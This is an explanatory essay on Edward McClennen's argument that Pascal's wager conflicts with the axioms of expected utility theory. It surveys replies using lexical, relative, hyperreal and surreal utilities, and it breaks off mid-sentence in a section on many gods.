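# McClennen's "Pascal's Wager and Finite Decision Theory": Infinite Payoffs and Expected Utility

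## What does Pascal's wager assume, and why maximize expected utility at all?

Pascal's wager is an argument that people ought to believe in God, or at least try to, because belief is the best bet. It comes from the notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal, published as the *Pensées* (1670). If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness. Pascal treated that prize as infinite, so even a small chance of it outweighs anything a person might gain by not believing. In a 1994 essay, the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that this reasoning undercuts itself, because the wager depends on the rule of maximizing expected utility, and decision theorists justify that rule from a set of assumptions that "logically excludes infinite utilities" (McClennen, quoted in Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, 2007).

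A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so a person who maximizes expected utility would take the bet.

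McClennen (1936–2013) taught at Washington University in St. Louis, Bowling Green, the London School of Economics and finally Syracuse. His best-known book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), was "an enormously influential critique of expected utility theory", according to Syracuse University's *Retired Philosophy Professor Edward McClennen Dies* (2013). "Pascal's Wager and Finite Decision Theory" appeared in *Gambling on God*, a volume of nine essays edited by the philosopher Jeff Jordan. Golding (1996), reviewing the book in *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, said that it was the first collection of its kind as far as he knew, and that only the essays by Philip Quinn, McClennen and Roy Sorensen were entirely new. Sorensen took nearly the opposite position to McClennen, arguing that decision theory must find some way to accommodate infinite value, though by Golding's account he was not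 sure how.

### The wager in three premises

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*, and its passage on the wager seems to mix several arguments. The one philosophers usually call "Pascal's wager" has three premises in its standard modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out.

The first premise is a table giving the utilities of wagering for God and against God, both if God exists and if God does not. Wagering for God means taking steps that one hopes will lead to belief, such as the holy water and masses Pascal recommended. In the table, f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite numbers.

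| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Readers disagree about f₂, the fate of someone who wagers against God when God exists. Some take it to be damnation and assign it minus infinity. But Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than mercy towards the elect, which fits a finite value better. The standard version keeps f₂ finite.

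The second premise is that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p. It can be tiny, but it cannot be zero or infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number). The third premise is that a rational person performs the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

Suppose that p = 0.01, and that someone puts a life of pointless piety at 10 and a life of worldly pleasure at 100, whether or not God exists. Then:

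EU(wager for God) = 0.01 × ∞ + 0.99 × 10 = ∞

EU(wager against God) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

The first line uses the arithmetic of the extended real numbers, the ordinary numbers with plus and minus infinity added. In this arithmetic infinity times any positive number is still infinity, and adding a finite number to infinity changes nothing. So the size of p drops out. Put one in a billion in place of 0.01 and the first line still comes to ∞. (The same arithmetic makes tossing a coin over whether to wager look as good as wagering outright, which is the basis of a separate objection.)

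With a finite prize, the probability matters a great deal. If salvation were worth 1,000, wagering for God at p = 0.01 would have an expected utility of 10 + 9.9 = 19.9, far below the 100 from wagering against. This person should wager for God only if p is above 1/11. Because Pascal makes the prize infinite, his argument applies even to people who think God's existence very unlikely.

Whether Pascal was aiming at such people is open to dispute. Golding holds that he was not. On his reading, Pascal turned to questions of value only because he thought the evidence for and against God was evenly balanced, and he brought in the infinite prize to answer someone who feared staking too much at even odds. The standard version, which allows any positive p, is more ambitious.

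Pascal also had a form of the rule in the third premise. He wrote that a gambler who stakes a certain sum for an uncertain gain acts reasonably if the stake and the gain are in proportion to the chances of winning and losing. Let W be the payout, f the price of playing and P the chance of winning. The player gives up f for certain and stands to gain W − f, so Pascal's proportion is f/(W − f) = P/(1 − P). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* show that this simplifies to f = P × W, the expected value of the bet. A one-in-four chance at 100 should cost 25, because the player then risks 25 to gain 75, and the chances of winning and losing are also in the ratio one to three.

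### From preferences to expected utility

One could treat maximizing expected utility as a basic principle, as simply what it means to pursue one's ends sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two kinds of argument for it. The older kind appeals to the long run. If a person takes the same bet over and over, the average winnings per bet will very probably settle close to the bet's expected utility. This does not help with a bet made only once, and *Pascal's wager revisited* (Jordan, 1998) points out that the wager is such a bet.

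The other kind of argument starts from preferences, and it is the one that matters for McClennen's objection. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published its classic form in 1944. They began with a person who can compare any two gambles, judging one better or both equally good, rather than with numbers for how good things are. They then asked what pattern those comparisons must follow for the person to count as maximizing expected utility.

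The notation A ≺ B means that the person prefers B to A, A ≼ B means that B is at least as good as A, and A ~ B means that the two are equally good. The gamble [pA, (1−p)B] yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C can be plain outcomes or gambles themselves. The version that Bartha uses, from a textbook by Michael Resnik, has five axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
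| Ordering | The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle. | A ≼ B or B ≼ A; if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C |
| Independence | Replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one, at the same probability, makes the gamble better. | If A ≺ B and 0 < p < 1, then [pA, (1−p)C] ≺ [pB, (1−p)C] |
| Monotonicity | Of two gambles with the same two prizes, the one with the higher chance of the better prize is preferred. | If A ≺ B and p > q, then [qB, (1−q)A] ≺ [pB, (1−p)A] |
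| Reduction of compound gambles | A gamble whose prizes are gambles is as good as the simple gamble with the same overall chances. | If G = [qA, (1−q)B] and H = [rA, (1−r)B], then [pG, (1−p)H] ~ [sA, (1−s)B], with s = pq + (1−p)r |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If C ≺ B ≺ A, then B ~ [pA, (1−p)C] for some p between 0 and 1 |

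Reduction is mostly a matter of calculating probabilities. If a coin toss decides whether I get a ticket with a 1/2 chance of a prize or one with a 1/4 chance, the axiom requires me to treat the arrangement as a single ticket with a 3/8 chance.

The usual defence of the rule against circular preferences is that people who have them can be exploited. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C can trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to get A back, and end up with what they started with but less money.

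Continuity is less obviously a requirement of rationality. Many people think they would not accept any chance of dying to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car. This is a fair reply to people who misdescribe their own preferences, but it does not settle whether someone who really would refuse every such gamble is irrational.

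Given these axioms, the expected utility theorem follows. If a person's preferences obey all five, there is a function u, which gives each outcome and gamble a real number, with two properties:

A ≼ B exactly when u(A) ≤ u(B)

u([pA, (1−p)B]) = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(B)

The first property is that preferred options get higher numbers. The second is that the utility of a gamble is its expected utility. Together they mean that a person who always picks the preferred option automatically picks the one with the highest expected utility.

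### How gambles measure utility

The theorem also gives the numbers a meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are choosing a holiday and like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The ranking alone does not show how far Bangkok is behind Cardiff. To find out, we can vary the odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until you find it exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is then at 0.75 if Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

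Either scale works, because we can choose the zero and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change any preferences.

Continuity guarantees that the procedure always has an answer. Suppose that a prize is worth 1,000, a sure good is worth 1, and getting nothing is worth 0. A gamble with chance p of the prize, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 1,000p. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls such a chance. At 1 in 500 the gamble is worth 2 and beats the sure good. At 1 in 2,000 it is worth a half and loses to it. In between, at 1 in 1,000, the two are equal:

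(1/1,000) × 1,000 + (999/1,000) × 0 = 1

We can also read the example in the other direction, starting from the person's preferences. If someone is indifferent between the sure good and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the prize, we assign the prize a utility of 1,000. If they were indifferent at one in a million, we would assign it 1,000,000. We set the utility by the probability at which the person is indifferent, and for any finite prize, however large, that probability is above zero.

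This is quite different from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill's older idea of utility as an amount of happiness, on which an infinite utility for heaven sounds natural. Jordan explains it as an endless succession of moments, each as full of happiness as the one before, so that the total has no limit. But the theorem concerns a number derived from preferences between gambles, and an endless quantity of happiness does not by itself make that number infinite. A Pascalian must also show that people, or rational people, treat salvation as infinitely good in their preferences.

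### What happens when an axiom fails

The theorem justifies the rule only for people whose preferences obey the axioms, and a famous case from the French economist Maurice Allais describes common preferences that violate them. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. First you choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. Then you choose between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on any other ticket. Here many people choose the chance at $2,500.

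No assignment of utilities fits both choices. If the first choice maximizes expected utility, then

0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

and if the second does, the same inequality holds the other way round. The culprit is independence. The two pairs of options differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each pair that payment is the same whichever option you choose, so it should make no difference. Some philosophers conclude that these people are irrational and others that independence is too strict, but on either view their preferences are not those of someone who maximizes expected utility.

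McClennen's case against Pascal rests on the rule's dependence on the axioms. Following the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, as Bartha reports, he took rationality to mean satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. Maximizing expected utility does this when the axioms hold. When they fail, the gamble a person most prefers need not be the one with the highest expected utility, so the calculation no longer shows what the person should choose. The theorem also supplies only real-valued utilities, as Herzberg stresses in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011), and ∞ is not a real number.

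## What does McClennen argue, and what does the argument establish?

McClennen's objection applies only to arguments that calculate expected utilities with an infinite prize, and some of Pascal's remarks on wagering don't involve such calculations. According to Jordan, McClennen found four versions of the wager in the *Pensées*. Golding says that McClennen analysed Pascal's text more than any other contributor to the 1994 volume did. Golding found this useful but somewhat frustrating, because Pascal left the text so rough.

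The first version needs no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows McClennen in setting it out like this:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | Everything is won | Life as before |
| Wagering against God | Misery | Life as before |

At worst, someone who wagers for God lives as before, which is also the best outcome for someone who wagers against. If God exists, the first person does far better. The encyclopedia compares this to a free bet on a magician's coin whose bias you don't know. Betting on heads pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while betting on tails pays nothing on heads and $1 on tails. You should bet on heads whatever the bias.

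This argument uses no expected utilities, so McClennen's main objection does not apply to it. But it works only if a pious life requires no sacrifice, and Pascal immediately imagined someone replying that "I may perhaps wager too much". If worldly pleasure is worth 100 and piety 10, the two entries on the right of the table are no longer equal, and the person who wagers for God is worse off if God does not exist. Whether the risk is worth taking then depends on the chances. In his next argument, Pascal therefore supposes that the chances are even and asks whether one would stake one life to win three. The expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives for a stake of one, so the bet is a good one, and ordinary decision theory can handle it because the prize is finite. The infinite prize makes a difference in the third argument, where Pascal lets the probability be as small as one likes.

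Commentators describe the role of uncertainty in McClennen's reading differently. In Jordan's account, the fourth version addresses a person in "radical uncertainty", who should give the alternatives equal probabilities and then calculate expected utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "uncertainty" only for decisions in which the person assigns no probabilities, and refers readers to McClennen for a reading of the first argument along those lines. It also identifies another argument at the end of Pascal's text, where he says that believers gain even in this life. That argument doesn't need expected utilities either. The version Jordan describes does need them, so an infinite prize would expose it to McClennen's objection, as it does the standard wager. That version also depends on treating ignorance as even odds, which is doubtful. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but it doesn't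 follow that it has a one-half chance of winning.

### The conflict with the axioms

Jordan credits McClennen with a case that uses the monotonicity axiom, in the form that Luce and Raiffa gave it. Compare a 90% chance of an infinite prize with a 10% chance of the same prize, where losing is worth 0 in both gambles:

EU(90% chance) = 0.9 × ∞ + 0.1 × 0 = ∞

EU(10% chance) = 0.1 × ∞ + 0.9 × 0 = ∞

Someone who follows the expected utility rule must be indifferent between gambles with the same expected utility, but the monotonicity axiom requires them to prefer the 90% chance. So they must violate one or the other. The same is true for any two different chances above zero.

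The problem also arises in decisions unrelated to religion. Jordan gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If opening it and getting wet each carry a remote chance of an infinitely bad outcome, then both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, whatever the weather forecast.

One natural repair is to let the probabilities break the tie. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer different chances of the same prize, we should prefer the act with the higher chance, even if the prize is infinite. Following McClennen and Sorensen, Bartha objects that this principle looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a systematic theory of preference. According to Bartha, McClennen granted that it is counterintuitive to treat all chances of an infinite prize as equally good, but pointed out that we cannot drop this result and still represent the person's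 preferences by expected utility. If someone prefers the 90% chance, it should have the higher expected utility, but the expected utility of both chances is ∞.

Golding raises a related worry, which he says McClennen reinforces. If the rule ranks a large chance of infinite bliss no higher than a tiny one, we may reasonably distrust it when we use it to compare an infinite good with a finite one, as Pascal needs to do. A tie-breaker doesn't address this worry, because wagering for God and wagering against God don't tie under the rule.

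Bartha shows that independence and continuity fail too. For independence, suppose that a fair coin gives you the infinite prize on heads. On tails you get either nothing, worth 0, or a modest good, worth 1. The second arrangement replaces one prize with a better one and changes nothing else, so you should prefer it. But:

EU(nothing on tails) = 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 0 = ∞

EU(modest good on tails) = 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 1 = ∞

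Continuity requires that some chance p of the infinite prize, with nothing otherwise, be exactly as good as the modest good for certain. The expected utility of this gamble is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 0. This is 0 when p is 0 and ∞ when p is anything more, so it never equals 1, the utility of the modest good. The utility of any finite prize can be measured by adjusting the odds until the two options are equally good, but no odds make them equal here.

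Herzberg states McClennen's objection in terms of continuity alone, while Jordan states it in terms of monotonicity. All three failures come from the same arithmetic that makes the probability of God's existence irrelevant in the standard wager.

This puts the Pascalian in a dilemma. If salvation has a finite utility, the expected utility theorem can justify the rule of maximizing expected utility, but the wager fails if the probability of God's existence is low enough. If salvation has the utility ∞, the probability no longer matters, but the Pascalian's preferences violate the theorem's axioms, so the theorem does not justify the rule.

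Bartha says that the infinite prize "undercuts" the appeal to expected utility and, more strongly, that the two premises cannot be held together, so the argument must be unsound. The weaker conclusion is safer. Losing one justification for maximizing expected utility does not make the rule false, and someone could accept it as a basic principle without a theorem to support it. That person would still have to explain why a basic principle of rationality makes a 10% chance of heaven as good as a 90% chance.

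### Two ways to value salvation above everything else

So far the infinite prize has been the ∞ of the extended real numbers. But a person can value salvation above every earthly good without being indifferent between a 90% and a 10% chance of it. Such a person might have a lexical preference for salvation, meaning that any chance of it is better than any amount of earthly good. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

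Bartha describes a way to represent this preference, which he takes from Hájek. Each outcome gets two numbers, one for earthly value and one for heavenly value. To compare two options, we look at the heavenly numbers first and use the earthly numbers only if the heavenly ones are equal. Let salvation be (0, 1), a modest earthly good (1, 0) and nothing (0, 0). We calculate expected values separately for each number. The three tests then come out as follows.

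| Test | Salvation worth ∞ | Lexical preference for salvation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: a 90% or a 10% chance of salvation | ∞ and ∞, a tie | (0, 0.9) beats (0, 0.1) |
| Independence: salvation on heads, and on tails either the modest good or nothing | ∞ and ∞, a tie | (0.5, 0.5) beats (0, 0.5) |
| Continuity: some chance p of salvation exactly as good as the modest good | ∞ if p is above 0, and 0 otherwise, so never 1 | (0, p) beats (1, 0) if p is above 0 and loses to it otherwise, so never equal |

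The lexical preference passes the first two tests whatever the numbers. Suppose that B is better than A, and we mix each with the same third option, giving A or B the probability p. The two mixtures differ by p × (B − A). Multiplying both parts of a pair by the same positive number does not change which part determines the comparison or which option is better, so the mixture containing B is still better. The same reasoning applies to monotonicity. If one gamble gives B with probability p and A otherwise, and another gives B with a lower probability q and A otherwise, they differ by (p − q) × (B − A). Since p − q is positive, the first gamble is better.

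Someone with the lexical preference should also wager for God. With the same values for piety and pleasure, and a probability of 0.01 that God exists, wagering for God comes to (10, 0.01) and wagering against comes to (100, 0). Wagering for God ranks higher, and would still rank higher if that probability were one in a billion.

A Pascalian who insists that heaven has infinite utility must defend preferences that are hard to take seriously. Subtracting a finite cost from ∞ leaves ∞, so this person would see no loss in paying a fortune to exchange a 90% chance of heaven for a 10% chance. The lexical Pascalian would refuse the exchange at any price, and has to argue only against the continuity axiom.

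Continuity is also the axiom with the weakest claim to be a requirement of rationality. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which tries to defend the axioms by showing how people who violate them can be exploited, reports compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but treats continuity as an exception. One could therefore reply that the Pascalian should keep the other axioms and look for a theorem that doesn't require continuity in its usual form. Herzberg replies this way, keeping independence and weakening continuity.

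McClennen's point still holds in a narrower form. The classical theorem requires continuity as well as the other axioms, so it justifies neither the calculation with pairs nor the calculation with ∞. It is also unclear whom a lexical wager could persuade. People who already prefer any chance of salvation to any earthly good hardly need the calculation, and it gives those who would trade a small enough chance of salvation for a pleasant life no reason to adopt that preference.

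### How much does the argument prove?

McClennen's readers disagree about what he was claiming. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him, with the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, among those who find the notion of infinite utility suspect. On this view salvation can have only a finite utility, so the wager's table of payoffs is wrong. Golding takes McClennen to claim that we can make no sense of infinite utility "within a Bayesian framework", by which Golding means the standard theory of probabilities and expected utilities. Outside that framework, on this reading, Pascal's use of expected value is questionable. Bartha reads McClennen as faulting the decision rule instead, while leaving open whether someone might find and justify a different principle for choices involving infinitely valuable outcomes.

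The calculations support the claim as Bartha reports it. They show that nobody can satisfy the axioms while assigning an outcome the utility ∞. To conclude that nobody can reasonably value anything infinitely, we would also have to show that rational people must obey continuity. A lexical preference for salvation violates that axiom but can satisfy all the others.

Golding agrees that Pascal needs some framework, but is not sure that it has to be the Bayesian one. His reply is incomplete, because he does not say which other framework would do. Jordan says a Pascalian could add that every axiomatic decision theory is controversial, and that theories built for finite utilities unsurprisingly cannot handle infinite ones. But he thinks that a Pascalian who abandons the standard theory must still explain why anyone should maximize expected utility outside it. He is not optimistic about this, since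 the long-run defence of the rule does not cover a single bet. He advises Pascalians to give up the infinite prize.

### Could McClennen rely on these axioms?

McClennen's appeal to the axioms of expected utility theory is somewhat odd, because four years before the essay on Pascal, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) had argued that the usual foundations for those axioms are much weaker than most theorists believed. Jordan cites the book as a powerful critique of the standard theory.

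The book's two main targets are the principles of ordering and independence. In its opening chapter, *Introduction and sketch of the main argument*, McClennen writes that the modern theory of rational choice "rests on" these two principles. He adds to ordering a condition that he thinks theorists usually leave unstated, that the ordering be "context free". The *Editors' Note* to a journal discussion in which he took part describes him as someone who would give up independence rather than ordering.

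A common defence of independence is that people who violate it cannot stick to their own plans. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains McClennen's answer with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to try an addictive drug and stop before it does any harm, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become addicted. But once this person has started, continuing will seem better than stopping. A myopic chooser starts and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts, then stops as planned despite wanting to continue. McClennen defended resolute choice, which also lets people with Allais's preferences carry out their plans when they choose in stages.

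He also questioned attempts to derive the two principles from more basic conditions on choice over time. In the chapter *Conclusions* (1990), he accepts that the derivation is logically correct but says that it does little to justify the principles, because anyone who finds a violation of independence reasonable can reject one of the conditions instead.

The case that Jordan attributes to McClennen concerns monotonicity, which is not one of the pair. Someone can give up independence without having to give up monotonicity. The people in Allais's example violate independence, but they can still prefer 34 winning tickets to 33 when the prize is the same.

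McClennen's objection is conditional. If the axioms are what justify maximizing expected utility, then a Pascalian who introduces an infinite prize loses that justification. McClennen can argue this without accepting the axioms himself. If the axioms are mistaken, the wager is in a worse position, because the theorem then gives no reason to maximize expected utility even when the payoffs are finite.

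McClennen's earlier views limit how far he can take the objection. He thinks that reasonable people may violate independence, so he cannot reject infinite utility merely because it does. To show that infinite utility is itself incoherent, he would need to defend at least one of the axioms it violates as a requirement on everyone. The conditional argument needs no such defence, which is another reason to prefer Bartha's account of McClennen's argument over the stronger ones.

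## Can decision theory be extended to infinite payoffs?

Those who think that rational people need not obey continuity can answer McClennen by extending decision theory to include the infinite prize. Sorensen took this position, as did the philosopher Alan Hájek in 1997.

One reason to extend decision theory to infinite payoffs is that some reasonable preferences do not fit the standard theory. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, imagine a woman, Theresa, choosing between two gods who each offer an infinitely good afterlife. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Odin is the true god and a 40% chance that Ra is, so she follows Odin. Every extra dollar is worth the same to her, yet no sum of money would persuade her to switch. If salvation had a finite utility n, switching would lower her expected utility by 0.6n − 0.4n = 0.2n, and a large enough bribe would make up for it. We might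 explain her refusal by supposing instead that money matters less to her as the sums grow. But she would also refuse if her probabilities differed by only 1/n, when switching would lower her expected utility by a single unit. To explain that refusal with finite utilities, we would have to say that all the money in the world is worth less than one unit to her.

Bartha finds similar preferences in ordinary morality, and they also violate continuity. Someone might think a gentle murder is less bad than a cruel one, and compare harmless outcomes in the usual way, but refuse to accept any chance of a murder in exchange for a better harmless outcome.

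These examples show that a person could have such preferences, but not that having them would be wise. Anyone who drives to the shops accepts some chance of killing a pedestrian, so few people follow Bartha's moral example consistently. Still, if continuity is optional, someone who violates it needs a theory of how to choose.

### The coin-toss problem

Giving up continuity does not save Pascal's own calculation. Suppose that you toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads, and wager against if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy. With the earlier numbers, where wagering against God is worth 100:

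EU(toss the coin) = 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 100 = ∞

Wagering for God only if a coin lands heads has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright, so Pascal's premises do not require you to wager outright. Antony Duff raised this problem in 1986, and Hájek developed it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). The same is true of wagering only if you win a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance. Even people who go out for a beer, or who practise devil worship, might end up wagering for God some day. If they give that a positive probability whatever they do, every act has infinite expected utility, and maximizing expected utility gives them no reason to choose one act over another.

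Hájek points out that a person whose coin lands tails still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next, so expected utility doesn't favor ignoring the coin and wagering.

Schlesinger's rule of preferring the higher chance would break the tie. Hájek finds the rule plausible, but notes that Pascal never used it, so the wager needs it as an extra premise. It is also unclear which act the rule recommends. Hájek and Jackson ask whether the best way to end up wagering is to try to wager, to intend to, or to do something else. Pascal's table includes none of these options.

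Hájek sets two requirements for any repair. First, the utility of salvation must outweigh everything else in the calculation, so that the probability of God's existence doesn't matter as long as it is positive. Second, a smaller chance of wagering for God must have a smaller expected utility, so that the coin toss is worse than the wager.

Several number systems meet both requirements, but Hájek thinks they misrepresent Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it" and thought of salvation as the best thing possible. Let S be the utility of salvation. Pascal's theology seems to require S + 1 = S, so that nothing could improve on salvation, while his argument requires 0.5 × S to be less than S. The ∞ of the extended real numbers meets the first condition but not the second. The first condition can't hold in a number system where subtraction works as usual, because subtracting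 S from both sides leaves 1 = 0. Hájek concluded that either Pascal's argument is invalid or salvation is not the best thing possible.

Lexical preferences face the same difficulty. Hájek notes that M. Hausner and Robert Thrall showed in 1954 that utility functions can represent such preferences. But if value can have an earthly and a heavenly dimension, it could also have a third that outranks both, and salvation would then be trivial beside a reward in that third dimension.

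### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha avoids giving salvation a utility of its own. He measures how good one outcome is compared with another, starting from a third outcome that he calls the base-point, which must be no better than either. When all the utilities are finite, the utility of A relative to B, with base-point Z, is a ratio:

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

If a prize is worth 1,000, a modest good is worth 1, and getting nothing is worth 0, then the prize has a utility of 1,000 relative to the modest good, with getting nothing as the baseline. Changing the zero or the unit of the scale does not change this ratio.

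Bartha then defines an infinite ratio without using any infinite numbers. Suppose that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as Z. Then:

U(A, B; Z) = ∞ exactly when B ≼ [pA, (1−p)Z] for every p above 0

In words, A is infinitely good relative to B if the person would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even though they get only Z if they lose. So salvation is infinitely good relative to a pleasant life for someone who would trade that life for any chance of salvation.

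The remaining values also come from preferences between gambles. As the chance of A rises in a gamble that otherwise gives Z, the gamble goes from worse than B to better than B at some threshold α. Someone who obeys continuity is indifferent between B and the gamble at the threshold. Without continuity, there is still a threshold, but the person may not be indifferent there. Bartha takes α as the utility of B relative to A, and 1/α as the utility of A relative to B. When B is a pleasant life and A is salvation, a Pascalian's threshold is 0, so the utility of B relative to A is 0 and the utility of A relative to B is ∞.

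He proves that if a person's preferences obey ordering, independence, monotonicity and reduction, there is exactly one such measure with the properties we expect of a ratio. The relative utility of a gamble is also the average of the relative utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. He drops only the continuity axiom, and he replaces the usual rule with maximizing expected utility relative to the best outcome.

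In Pascal's wager the best outcome is salvation. Its utility relative to itself is 1, and every earthly outcome has a utility of 0 relative to it. With a probability of 0.01 that God exists, the results are:

| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005 |
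| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wager beats the coin toss, and the coin toss beats refusing. The numbers depend on the probability, but the order is the same for any probability above zero. A 90% chance of salvation now scores 0.9 and a 10% chance scores 0.1, as monotonicity requires. Schlesinger's rule follows from the theory, which answers the complaint that the rule is ad hoc.

The cost is that differences among earthly goods disappear. A life of pleasure and a life of pointless piety both score 0, although the person prefers the first. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had made this objection to an earlier proposal that also used a bounded scale. Bartha replies that we can recover the lost information by choosing a different outcome for comparison. If we compare everything with a life of pleasure worth 100, using a base-point worth 0, the table becomes:

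| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| Wager against God | 1 | 1 |

This table shows that piety is worth a tenth as much as pleasure, but it makes the coin toss and the wager tie at ∞ again. Neither table captures both comparisons. Bartha uses the first table to choose an act, but it can also produce ties. For example, two religious lives with the same chance of salvation get the same score even if one is much more comfortable. He breaks such ties by discarding any act that is never better than another and sometimes worse, then recalculating from a new base-point if necessary.

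The scores in the first table are the same as the heavenly numbers in the lexical version of the wager, with the earthly numbers left out. Bartha adds a way to get them from preferences without deciding how many dimensions of value there are. He thinks this also escapes Hájek's dilemma. Halving the chance of salvation halves the score, but no outcome can have a relative utility of ∞ + 1, because the extended real numbers contain no such value. One could still ask why there couldn't be something infinitely better than salvation. Bartha answers that his theory allows for such a thing but is also consistent with there being none.

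### Infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic

Herzberg keeps a single utility for each outcome but takes it from the hyperreal numbers. These include all the real numbers, infinite numbers and infinitesimals, and they follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If salvation is worth an infinite hyperreal H, the earlier figures give:

EU(wager for God) = 0.01H + 9.9

EU(toss a coin) = 0.005H + 54.95

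EU(wager against God) = 100

The wager beats the coin toss by 0.005H − 45.05, which is infinite.

If B ranks between A and C, Herzberg's weaker form of continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be worse than B and another be better, but it allows the chances to be infinitesimal. If salvation has infinite utility H, a 1/H chance of it, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of exactly 1, so a gamble for salvation can equal a modest good. In return, he strengthens independence to cover infinitesimal chances and requires that the person be able to compare gambles that involve them.

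Chen and Rubio give an example in which someone might have preferences this fine, though it is fair to ask whether anyone does. A lottery has infinitely many tickets, one for each whole number, and each is equally likely to win $10. A person might gladly accept a free ticket but refuse to pay any amount for one. The ticket is then worth more than nothing to that person but less than every positive sum, which suggests an infinitesimal chance of winning.

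But allowing infinitesimal probabilities creates a new difficulty for Pascal. If someone thinks the probability of God's existence is 1/H, wagering for God has an expected utility of just under 11, far below the 100 from wagering against. The standard wager rules out infinitesimal probabilities, but that is harder to justify in a theory that depends on them to restore continuity.

Herzberg also constructs a set of utilities that meets both of Hájek's conditions. It contains the real numbers and a value qI for every q above 0 and up to 1, where I is the utility of salvation. Adding a finite number to I leaves it unchanged, but 0.5I is less than I. The set avoids the contradiction because I cannot be subtracted. His theorem for these utilities applies only to someone who is indifferent between all outcomes except salvation. Such a person thinks that believers are no worse off overall than unbelievers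 if God does not exist, and that unbelievers are no worse off if God does exist.

That assumption removes most of the original problem. Someone who cares only about salvation does not violate continuity, because no outcome lies strictly between salvation and everything else. We could represent their preferences with ordinary utilities of 1 and 0, without an infinite value. The theorem does not cover the person in our example, who prefers pleasure to piety.

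Herzberg wrote in 2011 that he did not see how to prove a similar theorem for the surreal numbers, a still larger system that the mathematician John Conway invented. Chen and Rubio offer one, limited to decisions with finitely many possible states. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, but replace ordinary continuity with a version in which the probability that makes two options equally good can be a surreal number. Their theory implies that some finite bribe would win Theresa over if her probabilities for Odin and Ra differed by a small enough infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that it cannot represent someone who would still refuse.

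They reject Hájek's complaint that there is always a number larger than the one assigned to salvation. Utilities represent preferences, and we choose the scale. We could assign an apple the infinite number ω and salvation ω², and the preferences would be the same as with 1 and ω. The existence of a larger number doesn't mean that a better outcome exists. I find no gap in this reply as a point about decision theory. Likewise, if the best prize on a finite scale is worth 1,000, it doesn't follow that a prize worth 1,001 is available. Hájek's dilemma is then mainly an objection to calling the repaired argument Pascal's.

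### Many gods

Surreal utilities also make it possible to calculate when several gods offer infinite rewards and punishments. In an example from Chen and Rubio, Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. Two of the options look like this:

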